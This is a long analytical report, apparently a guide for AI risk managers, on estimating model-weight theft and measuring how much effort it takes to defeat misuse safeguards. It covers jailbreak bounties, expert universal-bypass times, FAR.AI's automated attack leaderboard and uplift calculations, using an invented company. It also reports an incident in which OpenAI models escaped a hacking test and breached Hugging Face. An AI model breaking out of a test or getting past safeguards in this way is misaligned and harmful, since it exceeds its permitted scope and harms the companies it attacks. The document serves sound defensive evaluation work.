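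A credible finding that Larkfield was at level 3 would support a low estimate of each criminal campaign's chance of success. It would provide almost no evidence about campaigns by state agencies, and Larkfield would need a separate, much higher estimate for each of those.

### The public record of thefts

Few cases of lost model weights are publicly known. In 2024 RAND knew of one clear case, and perhaps a second, in which a leading model leaked and its developer could not undo the loss. Meta's language model appeared online in 2023, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed a leak of one of its models in January 2024. RAND describes both as leaks, and neither is an established case of a criminal group or a state breaking in.

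In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had reached its internal datasets and service credentials. It was the best-known breach of the year, but it did not involve the theft of secret weights. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*).

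| Case | What attackers or leakers obtained | Use for estimating weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of a leading language model | Shows that weights can leave a developer's control for good |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of a model reportedly close to GPT-4 in performance | A doubtful second case |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | Evidence about break-ins at AI companies, but not a theft of secret weights |

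If there were ten leading developers over the four years from 2023 to 2026, the two leaks would give a rate of 2 / 40 = 0.05 leaks per developer per year. That is close to Larkfield's invented 0.07, but the agreement means little. The number of developers is an assumption, and counting five would double the rate while counting twenty would halve it. The calculation also treats companies with very different security as alike.

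The assessor must also decide what counts as theft. RAND's list of vectors includes distillation, which means training an imitation of a model on its answers. Larkfield's question is about a full copy of the weights, so Larkfield should record an imitation but not count it as a theft.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

A company with no known thefts might have a low risk, but a higher risk could easily produce the same record. Suppose that Larkfield has gone five years without a known theft. If every theft came to light, the chance of such a record would be 70 per cent at a rate of 0.07 thefts a year and 21 per cent at a rate of 0.31. The record would therefore favour the lower rate by a little more than three to one.

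That ratio shrinks if some thefts stay hidden. If only half were detected, the chance of having no known thefts would be 84 per cent at the lower rate and 46 per cent at the higher, and the evidence would favour the lower rate by less than two to one. A detection rate of one half is not especially pessimistic. Participants in the January 2025 poll that Dean cites gave a 47 per cent chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole leading US weights in 2027. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. RAND concludes that an estimate based only on detected operations would be systematically too low.

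How strongly a lack of known thefts suggests that none occurred depends on the attacker. Criminals who steal weights will probably try to sell them, publish them or demand a ransom, and each of those makes discovery more likely. A spy agency can use its copy quietly for years. Larkfield's clean record is therefore better evidence about theft by organised criminals, which is what it asked about, than about theft by states.

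The past rate of theft is also a poor guide to the future rate because the weights used to be worth less. Participants in a discussion described by FAS were concerned that security was lagging behind the weights' growing strategic value. According to Gupta, US officials had disclosed by late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. An intelligence agency that saw little point in stealing a chatbot in 2023 might try hard to steal a model that can do that. If so, an estimate based on even a perfect count of past thefts would be too low.

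### Breaking a campaign into steps

An attack tree is a diagram that starts from the theft and works backwards through everything an attacker would have to do. It lets a manager replace one very uncertain number with several that specialists can discuss separately. Larkfield might break its invented 3 per cent into three steps:

1. The attackers get into the company's network (50 per cent).
2. Having got in, they reach a system that holds the weights (30 per cent).
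3. Having reached it, they copy the weights out before anyone stops them (20 per cent).

All three steps must succeed, so Larkfield multiplies their chances: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3 per cent. The tree also shows where an improvement would help. If better monitoring cut the third step's chance of success from 20 to 10 per cent, the overall chance would fall from 3 to 1.5 per cent.

Most trees have several branches, because attackers can take different routes. If a route through a supplier had a separate 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one route works would rise from 3 to about 4.9 per cent. RAND stresses that different kinds of attack can provide independent paths to the weights, and that spending more on one defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. Leaving out a branch makes the total too low, so it helps to check the tree against RAND's list of 38 attack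 vectors, though RAND assumes there are others that security experts don't yet know about.

The multiplication is correct only if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. The 30 per cent must be the chance of reaching the weights for attackers who have already got into the network. If Larkfield instead starts afresh when testing each step, a weakness shared by several steps can make the product badly wrong.

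Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Larkfield has such a weakness, such as a single administrator's account that controls the network, the storage and the monitoring. If the weakness exists, attackers have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each step. Without it, their chances are just low enough to keep the overall averages at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Testing each step separately would on average give the same three figures as before, but the chance that one campaign succeeds would now be about 8.5 per cent. Most of that comes from cases in which the weakness exists and all three defences fail together.

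The weakness also links the two campaigns that Larkfield expects in a year, since both would encounter the same account. Putting 8.5 per cent into the rate formula gives a 16 per cent chance of at least one theft. Treating the weakness as common to both campaigns gives about 12 per cent, because the successes tend to fall in the same years. Both results are well above the original 6.8 per cent. As with a bypass that might become public, the remedy is to estimate the probability of the shared event first, here any single failure that would defeat several defences.

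### Published forecasts

Forecasters have also tried to estimate the risk of theft directly. Dean cites a November 2024 workshop on AI security where 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state "will most likely steal" leading weights from a US company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78 per cent is the share of participants who agreed with the statement, not the probability of theft. If "most likely" means a chance of at least 50 per cent over roughly five years, the rate formula gives a λ of at least 0.14 a year. That figure covers all US companies together and only state attackers, so it can't replace Larkfield's 0.07, which is for one company and organised criminals. The participants had also chosen to attend a workshop about AI security, so they may have taken the threat more seriously than other specialists would.

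Dean's own forecast, in the AI 2027 scenario, is that China steals the leading US company's most advanced model in early 2027, when the company has level 3 security, and that the US government finds out within a month. Dean expected the company to be at level 2 at the end of 2025 and at level 3 by December 2026.

Dean's forecast of security levels was fairly close to the reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 in late 2026, though it was slightly too optimistic if Rosen is right. The comparison is loose because Dean's levels require a 95 per cent chance of withstanding an attempt, and the reviewers do not appear to have measured that chance.

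In late 2026 it was still too early to judge the forecast of a theft, and it may remain hard to judge afterwards. If 2027 passes without news of one, the forecast may have been wrong, the thieves may have escaped notice, or the government may have found out and kept quiet. A scenario also describes one course of events in detail without giving its probability. Dean raised some of the poll results to fit the story, including the 47 per cent chance that the government would notice a theft within a month. A manager can use the scenario to check whether an estimate has left out an important kind of attacker, but should not take a value for λ from it.

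### How AI changes the rate

AI systems that are good at hacking can increase both the number of campaigns and the chance that each one succeeds. The clearest example in the record is the breach of Hugging Face, which said that an autonomous AI system drove the attack from start to finish. The Indian Express reports that the system took many thousands of actions over a single weekend. Metz notes that the models had reduced safeguards for the test, and OpenAI had instructed them to pursue advanced attacks. A criminal using the ordinary service would first have had to get past the safeguards.

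Criminals may be able to avoid that obstacle by using a model with public weights. Anthropic claims that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has weak safeguards. It also claims that the model's hacking abilities are in the same class as those of its own Mythos, whose release Anthropic at first limited (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, so these claims need independent confirmation.

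Anthropic has also said that AI now lets people working alone run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). If that is true of even a few people, RAND's categories become harder to use, because RAND assumed that skill, money and staff rise together, so that an attacker with $10,000 is much less capable than one with $10 million. RAND also scored the feasibility of each vector as it was in 2024, and warned that some of the scores could change substantially.

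Larkfield can put these changes into its formula. If the number of campaigns rose from two a year to six and each still had a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance of a theft within the year would rise from 6.8 to 17 per cent. If the chance of success per campaign also doubled to 6 per cent, the chance of a theft would be 31 per cent. When the rate changes during the year, λt becomes the sum of the monthly rates. For example, if Larkfield faced one campaign in the first half of the year at 3 per cent and another in the second half at 6 per cent, the total including insiders would be 0.10, which gives a 9.5 per cent chance of a theft. All these inputs are invented, and no published figure shows how much AI has changed the number of weight-theft campaigns or their chance of success.

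Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face discovered the breach with a detection system that used an AI model to pick out the important signals in its server logs. Its staff then wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but a commercial model's safeguards blocked their requests because the model could not distinguish the staff from attackers. They instead used GLM 5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Zhipu AI, which they could run on their own computers. Dean tentatively expects the advantage to shift towards defenders from 2028. Until then, attackers may gain more because they can adopt a new model as soon as it appears, whereas Dean expects defenders to need about a year to move from level 3 to level 5, even if this is a top government priority.

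Larkfield's threat profiles also leave out the kind of attacker behind the Hugging Face breach. Nobody at OpenAI intended to attack another company; the models broke in to find information that would help them in the test. A similar accident could expose weights without any criminal group planning to steal them, so Larkfield would need a separate term in λ for attacks by other developers' models.

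NIST recommends that developers reassess the risk of unauthorized access as they add security measures. If they learn that the risk has increased, NIST advises them to adjust or halt further development until the risk is under control. Attack tools are improving so quickly that a yearly review could leave Larkfield relying on an estimate that is months out of date. It would do better to decide in advance which events require a new estimate, such as the release of an open-weight model with much stronger hacking skills or the discovery of a break-in at a company with similar defences.

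## Measuring how much effort it takes to defeat misuse safeguards

Developers can measure safeguard bypasses much more directly than weight theft. A realistic attempt to steal the weights would take a team months, but testers can attack a deployed service thousands of times, much as a malicious customer would, and time each success. The result is an amount of effort, such as 20 hours of skilled work, which a risk manager still has to convert into a change in risk.

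The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) has five steps. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, asks developers to:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop
2. Describe the safeguards they plan to use
3. Gather evidence that those safeguards work
4. Plan how to reassess them regularly
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough

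It also recommends that outsiders gather or check the evidence. Larkfield has largely done the first step, because its question specifies novices who need sustained help attacking a company network. Clymer and colleagues show how to get a number from the third step.

### Requests and grades

The test starts with a set of harmful requests written by experts on the threat. Clymer and colleagues want the set to cover every stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If most of Larkfield's requests were about choosing a victim and only a few were about breaking in, testers could score well by getting help that hardly mattered.

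Testing every kind of cyberattack is difficult because there are so many ways to carry one out. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get help with the rest, though the developer needs evidence or expert judgement to support that inference. Some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, but the developer can use milder substitutes if it can show that the safeguards block both equally thoroughly.

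A grader then scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it matches the pre-mitigation model's answer to the same request. Counting refusals would be less informative, because a model can appear to comply while leaving out or garbling what the attacker needs.

The score also depends on what the testers know. In the most realistic test, they don't know the correct answer and are penalized for each wrong one they submit, because a real attacker would lose time following bad instructions. An easier version drops the penalty and only limits how often testers can submit. Anthropic used this version in a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses), and Clymer and colleagues use it in their example. The easiest version tells testers in advance what the answer should contain. The easier the test, the more it overstates what attackers could do, which is safer than understating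 it.

### Recruiting and paying the red team

The testers' effort is a reasonable lower limit on the attackers' effort only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Larkfield's profile describes novices, so its testers should be better than a typical novice at getting past safeguards, but they don't need to be the world's best hackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and also run a public bounty, because a varied group will try a wider range of methods.

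In the example, contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their results reveal. To discourage low effort, the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others. Contractors should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders benefit if the model passes the test and goes on sale. The developer pays bounty participants only if they succeed.

Testers should also have every resource a novice would have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and any information the developer publishes about its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues give testers an advantage over real attackers by letting them fulfil the requests in any order. Testers can start with the easiest, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages.

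### Evasion cost curves

Each tester's results form an evasion cost curve, which plots the time spent defeating safeguards against the number of harmful requests fulfilled. In a hypothetical test of Larkfield's service, one tester spends 30 hours finding a universal bypass and then needs three minutes per request. A second tester never finds one and spends two hours on each request.

| Requests fulfilled | Tester with a universal bypass | Tester without one |
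|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 | 30.5 hours | 20 hours |
| 50 | 32.5 hours | 100 hours |

The second tester's approach is quicker if the attack needs ten answers, but the universal bypass takes about a third as long if it needs 50. A single figure for "hours to defeat the safeguards" wouldn't show this difference, so Larkfield also has to estimate how many answers its novices would need.

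Clymer and colleagues combine the testers' curves into a distribution of the time needed to get r requests fulfilled, written E(r), and extend it beyond the point where testing stopped. If novices work alone, the typical tester is the best guide to how long they will take. But if bypasses spread on public forums, the fastest tester may be a better guide, because everyone else can copy the method.

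### Adding the cost of bans and repairs

Repeated account bans would leave testers less time to look for weaknesses and make their results vary more because of luck. Clymer and colleagues therefore leave the accounts open during the main test. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies them and adds a fixed amount to their time.

A second red team measures that amount by trying to get back onto the service despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of checks. Suppose the result for Larkfield is six hours per ban. If the first tester in the table would have lost two accounts while searching, the time for 50 requests rises from 32.5 to 44.5 hours. If the second tester would have lost one account for every ten requests, the time rises from 100 to 130 hours.

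Counting only the time a ban adds may understate how much bans help, because it leaves out deterrence. In the same example, the developer may report serious cases to the police, and some attackers would give up after a warning even if they could return within six hours.

The developer in the example updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered bypasses. A tester who found a universal bypass could use it on every request in the set before the next update, but a real attacker might be able to use only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore run the update every 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled three requests, whichever comes first. They assume a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three in one day.

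### Anthropic's public trials

Anthropic has tested its safeguards with large groups of outsiders. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first bounty offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass that would make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of them found such a bypass.

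That version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a less restrictive version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, one with a universal bypass.

These totals combine the time of hundreds of people, many of whom might never have succeeded. The person who found the universal bypass spent only a small part of the total, so an attacker wouldn't necessarily need 3,700 hours. The evasion cost curves of individual testers would be more useful, because they would show how long the successful testers took and how many others failed.

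The two trials also show why a manager should ask how often a safeguard blocks ordinary users. A safeguard that refuses nearly everything easily resists attacks, but a company won't keep using it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's.

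### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute uses a small number of specialists and records how long they take to find a universal bypass. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares tests of biological misuse safeguards on two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first model. The second required a new method and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as much effort. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal bypass for every system it had tested.

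An improvement from ten minutes to seven hours is substantial, but it applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, reports about five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Larkfield is concerned about network attacks, so it couldn't use a biology result, whether a rival's or its own, to estimate how long its novices would need.

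The institute attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from a public competition, the institute found that scores on a science test explained about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance between models. A developer can't assume that its next model will resist misuse better just because it is more capable.

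Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that the time depends on what the expert already knows. Someone who spent seven hours developing a new method may need much less time to adapt it to the next model. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but anyone who obtains a finished attack may need almost no time to use it. The seven hours are therefore best understood as the time a specialist needs to develop the method the first time.

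The institute needed six hours to develop a universal bypass for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years, to search automatically for universal bypasses of the later GPT-5.6, according to the model's system card (a 2026 document about its safety testing).

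The institute still found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, according to an account of the system card on Penligent, a security company's website. The bypasses reportedly supported long tasks, such as finding software flaws, with no apparent loss of performance. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The computing time spent on a search is evidently a poor guide to how long a skilled person would need.

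Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, the difficulty of an attack depends less on the attacker's skill and more on the price of computing, the number of requests needed and how quickly the developer notices them.

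### Thousands of automated trials

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured the cost of defeating safeguards in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of four companies' leading models with 1,000 attacks that a program assembled at random from a catalogue of known techniques. An experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from the same catalogue.

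The tests covered five domains of threat (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 harmful requests in each. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the testers used three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. In the final round, it counted as a universal bypass if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the domain's 72 requests. Clymer and colleagues define a universal bypass more strictly, as one that gives the same response as unrestricted access.

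| Model | Universal bypasses in 1,000 random trials | Universal bypasses in 500 expert-chosen trials | Average cost per bypass in random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Even on the weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random search found no universal bypass for biological requests. This fits the institute's finding that companies defend best against biological misuse. Timm and colleagues think the strong results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reflect more than a year of work on several layers of safeguards.

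The average cost is the total amount spent on testing a model, divided by the number of universal bypasses found. For Grok 4.5, the testers spent about $3,650 and found 63, which gives $58 each. But an attacker needs only one bypass, and 63 successes may include many slight variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which multiplies:

price per request × requests per attack tested × number of attacks tested before a success

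It also corrects for successful attacks that resemble one another. The hypothetical attacker tests each attack on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise uses about 100 requests to confirm it is reliable. Under these assumptions, finding one universal bypass costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Both ranges exclude biology, where there were no successes to base an estimate on.

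If the attacker skips the quick check and tests every attack fully, the estimate for cyber requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $581 to about $6,200. The models' ranking did not change when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any dollar figure.

They also warn that the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. For anyone else, the figures show which models are harder to defeat, but not what an attack would cost. The testers didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Earlier research found that bypasses could make a model's answers worse, though Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappeared as models became more capable. The trials also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more but can be particularly effective against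 the best-defended models.

### No successes in 1,000 trials

A test with no successes doesn't show that the chance of success is zero. If each trial has a chance p of success and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−np)

To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05. Any higher value of p would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, np must be about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound is:

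p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3 per cent. The same reasoning showed that 99 failed break-ins were needed to rule out a 3 per cent chance of weight theft, but a developer can run 1,000 automated trials much more easily than 99 serious penetration tests.

| Trials without a success | 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
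| 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% |

The 0.3 per cent bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test, so it does not cover methods outside FAR.AI's catalogue. The catalogue allows more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3 per cent of 100 million is 300,000. Hundreds of thousands of attacks in the catalogue could therefore work against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though none of the tested attacks did.

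A determined attacker doesn't choose attacks at random. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent of the random attacks were universal bypasses, compared with 77 per cent of those the experienced red-teamer chose from the same catalogue. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8 and 46 per cent. The rate for random attacks is therefore a poor guide to the rate for one skilled person, and a poorer one still for someone who invents new methods.

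FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 produced no universal bypass, yet the UK institute's experts had found one in every round of testing before launch. These results are compatible because OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by the time FAR.AI ran its tests. The institute's experts could also develop new attacks for long cyber tasks, while FAR.AI used predetermined attacks in ordinary text exchanges. A manager who took 0.3 per cent as a skilled attacker's chance of success would have badly underestimated it.

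The trials are also probably not independent, because attacks built from the same ingredients tend to fail for the same reasons. In an extreme hypothetical case, 1,000 trials might consist of 50 basic ideas, each in 20 versions that always succeed or fail together. The test would then amount to only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

FAR.AI also used the rule of three to estimate costs for the models it couldn't defeat. Where no trial succeeded, Timm and colleagues used three as the number of successes and calculated a lower limit of about $14,200 for finding a universal bypass. Doubling the number of failed trials would roughly double that limit, even if the safeguards stayed the same. The limit also applies to the average cost of a random search, and some searches would cost less. At a success rate of 0.3 per cent, about one searcher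 in four would find a bypass within the first 100 trials.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the cost differs more than a hundredfold between the models. This figure compares a measured cost for the weaker models with a lower limit for the stronger ones. The real difference could be much greater for someone using FAR.AI's method, or much smaller for someone with a better method.

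The same rule works for hours if successes arrive at a constant rate. Anthropic's first trial had no success in about 3,000 hours, so the upper bound is 3 / 3,000, or one universal bypass per 1,000 hours. The successor's 1,700 hours without a success give a weaker bound of about one per 570 hours, even though the newer safeguards may well be stronger. Both bounds are for an average hour of those testers' work, so an expert could still succeed in seven hours.

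### When the grader misses successes

FAR.AI's trials produced too many answers for people to read, so an AI model graded them. To check the grader, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones.

The grader's 23.6 per cent miss rate applies to single answers, so it is not the share of universal bypasses that the tests missed. A universal bypass has to succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests. If the grader overlooked 23.6 per cent of successful answers at random, an attack that really worked on all 72 requests would score 55 on average, just above the pass mark, and would fall short about a third of the time. An attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would fall short about 85 per cent of the time. Under that assumption, the tests would miss far more than 23.6 per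 cent of the attacks that work on barely enough requests to pass.

The effect could also be tiny. If a model refuses nearly every request, there are few successes for the grader to miss, and correcting its mistakes wouldn't bring any attack close to 54. The grader also missed a larger share of successful answers on biology (33 per cent) than on cyber topics (11 per cent).

The check provides the least information about the models with the fewest recorded successes. All the successful answers in the sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, an older version of Grok. The 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successes, so the check could not measure how often the grader misses successes from those models. Timm and colleagues conclude that their tests may have produced more bypasses than they counted, but that the comparison between models still holds. To look for missed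 successes from a model with few or no recorded ones, a developer could have people read the answers from the attacks that came closest to succeeding.

### Signs of a misleading test

A safeguard can appear strong because the testers had little reason to defeat it. A manager should ask how the developer paid them and whether they earned more by succeeding. Employees who own shares or want the launch to go ahead on time may stop looking too soon, and even independent testers can get bored. A small bounty may attract few skilled people. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes buying bypasses on black markets when a novice could afford them, which would also show the developer whether its own rewards are competitive.

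Short tests are another common problem. If the UK institute had stopped after four hours, it would have recorded no universal bypass for the model that took seven hours to defeat. A report that "testers found no bypass" therefore needs to include how many people tested the model, how many hours each spent and which methods they could use. Clymer and colleagues propose letting testers continue for months after release, since real users can also keep trying for that long.

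Developers can also tune their safeguards to the test, sometimes without meaning to. If they train a classifier on the red team's attacks and then test it with the same people and requests, the score will improve more than the protection does. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by hiding the requests from the staff who build the safeguards, and by allowing training on the testers' attacks only through the routine repairs that the deployed service would also receive. FAR.AI's tests may become less informative in a similar way, because it published its standard partly so that developers would fix the weaknesses the tests cover. Once they have done so, a pass will be weaker evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks.

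Finally, the system in the test may differ from the one that customers use. Some versions of a service may lack safeguards, and giving the model more time to reason can make it harder to defeat. FAR.AI sent text requests through the companies' APIs, so its results don't cover models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In the GPT-5.5 test that The Decoder describes, the institute could not verify the safeguards' final configuration, so its figure of six hours applies only to the version it attacked. The released version could have been stronger or weaker.

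## Turning measured effort into a change in risk

If a red team needs 40 hours to find a bypass, the developer knows how much work the safeguards add, but not how much they reduce the chance of harm. That depends on how long attackers are willing to work and how much time the model would save them. Forty hours is five working days. A novice who gives up after 20 days would spend a quarter of that time on the search, while one who persists for 180 days would spend less than 3 per cent. A sensible attacker won't spend five days on a bypass if the model saves only three days of work, but the five days would hardly deter an attacker who stands to save four months.

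Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in a calculation they call an uplift model. They treat the safeguards as a delay and calculate how much that delay lowers an attacker's chance of success in the time available. The calculation is most useful when the answer isn't obvious. Experts may not need it when evading the safeguards clearly takes far more time than the AI's help would save.

### How the calculation works

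The calculation covers three situations: nobody has the AI model, attackers have it without safeguards, or attackers have it with its safeguards. It needs seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from one success | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How common attempts of each length t are | Threat experts |
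| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the model | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the pre-mitigation model | Threat experts, using capability evaluations |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day with the pre-mitigation model | Threat experts, using capability evaluations |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red-team test of the safeguards |

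Only the last row comes from the red team. The other rows depend on expert judgement and capability evaluations, so even a perfect test of the safeguards would leave the answer uncertain.

The risk in each situation is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success over attempts of every length:

Risk without the model = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

Risk with the safeguarded model = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

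The uplift is the second risk minus the first. In the published version, the equation for the risk without the model has p_pre where it should have p_none. This must be a mistake, because Clymer and colleagues define p_none as the chance of success when nobody has the model, and they don't use it in any other equation. With p_pre there, the uplift would be negative whenever the safeguards slowed anyone down.

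The remaining curve, p_post, is the chance of success with the safeguarded model. It comes from shifting the pre-mitigation curve by the time spent on evasion:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, so 15 requests take five days with the pre-mitigation model. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another five days, the novice has the same chance of success after ten days as they would have had after five days without the safeguards. In symbols, p_post(10) = p_pre(5).

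### Larkfield's novices

Larkfield can now apply this to novices who want to attack a company network. All its inputs are invented. It expects 10 attempts a year, of which 60 per cent last 20 working days, 30 per cent last 60 days and 10 per cent last 180 days.

In its hypothetical test, the tester without a universal bypass needed 130 hours for 50 requests, or 2.6 hours per request, including the time for bans. A novice making three requests a day would spend about eight hours on evasion for every eight-hour day of other work. If that pace continues beyond 50 requests, the safeguards double the time needed, so a 20-day attempt achieves only what ten days would achieve with the pre-mitigation model.

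| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with the pre-mitigation model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 180 days | 10% | 1% | 4% | 1.8% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.019 | 0.082 | 0.0348 |

The bottom row weights each chance by how common that length of attempt is and multiplies by the number of attempts. For the column without the model:

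10 × (0.6 × 0.0005 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.019

Attackers would succeed about once every 53 years without the model, once every 12 years with the pre-mitigation model, and once every 29 years with the safeguarded model. The safeguards therefore cut the uplift by about 75 per cent, from 0.063 successes a year (0.082 − 0.019) to 0.0158 (0.0348 − 0.019). If each success costs $10 million, the lowest damage that counts in Larkfield's question, the expected extra damage falls from $630,000 to $158,000 a year.

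The total number of successes falls by only 58 per cent, because Larkfield's safeguards can't stop people who would have succeeded without its model. A developer that reports the cut in uplift should therefore also report the total.

Novices who persist for 180 days make only 10 per cent of attempts but account for about half the expected successes in every column. If they made 20 per cent of attempts and the 20-day group shrank to 50 per cent, the uplift with safeguards would rise by about half, to 0.0235. Larkfield would therefore learn more from evidence about the most persistent attackers than from a slightly better estimate of the typical attacker.

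The table also shows how much delay would be enough to remove the uplift. With the pre-mitigation model, a novice reaches a 1 per cent chance of success in 60 days instead of 180, and a 0.2 per cent chance in 20 days instead of 60, so the model makes the work three times as fast. Safeguards would have to triple the novice's time with the model to remove the uplift at those points, since doubling it would still leave the novice faster than without the model. With a longer delay, the equation gives a negative uplift, which assumes that attackers keep using a tool that slows them down. Some might, but Larkfield shouldn't count on it, and should never let p_post fall below p_none.

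Larkfield originally asked how likely each novice is to get past the safeguards and keep getting useful answers. The calculation gives an equivalent figure, not that probability itself. The safeguards leave 0.0158 / 0.063, or 25 per cent, of the original uplift, so the expected harm is the same as if each novice had a 25 per cent chance of using the model without any safeguards and otherwise got no help from it. Larkfield can use that figure when it multiplies probabilities together, but it is not a forecast that a quarter of novices will find a bypass.

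For the same reason, Larkfield shouldn't average its testers' hours before using the curve. If three in four novices never got past the safeguards and the fourth lost no time, the average delay would be enormous, but a quarter of the uplift would remain. It is safer to use the curve to find the chance of success for each tester's evasion time, then average those chances.

### One-time and repeated costs

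The 75 per cent cut depends on novices having to spend time on evasion for every request. Larkfield's other tester found a universal bypass after 42 hours, including the time for bans, and then needed only three minutes per request. For a novice who does the same, the safeguards add a single delay of about five days, however long the attempt lasts. The chance of success after 60 days is then the same as the chance after 55 days without the safeguards.

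The table below compares the two kinds of cost. Where it needs the pre-mitigation curve between known points, it assumes a straight line.

| Cost of evasion | Expected successes a year | Uplift | Cut in uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-mitigation model) | 0.082 | 0.063 | None |
| 2.6 hours on every request | 0.035 | 0.016 | 75% |
| Five days, once | 0.074 | 0.055 | 12% |
| One hour, once, to obtain a shared bypass | 0.082 | 0.063 | Less than 1% |

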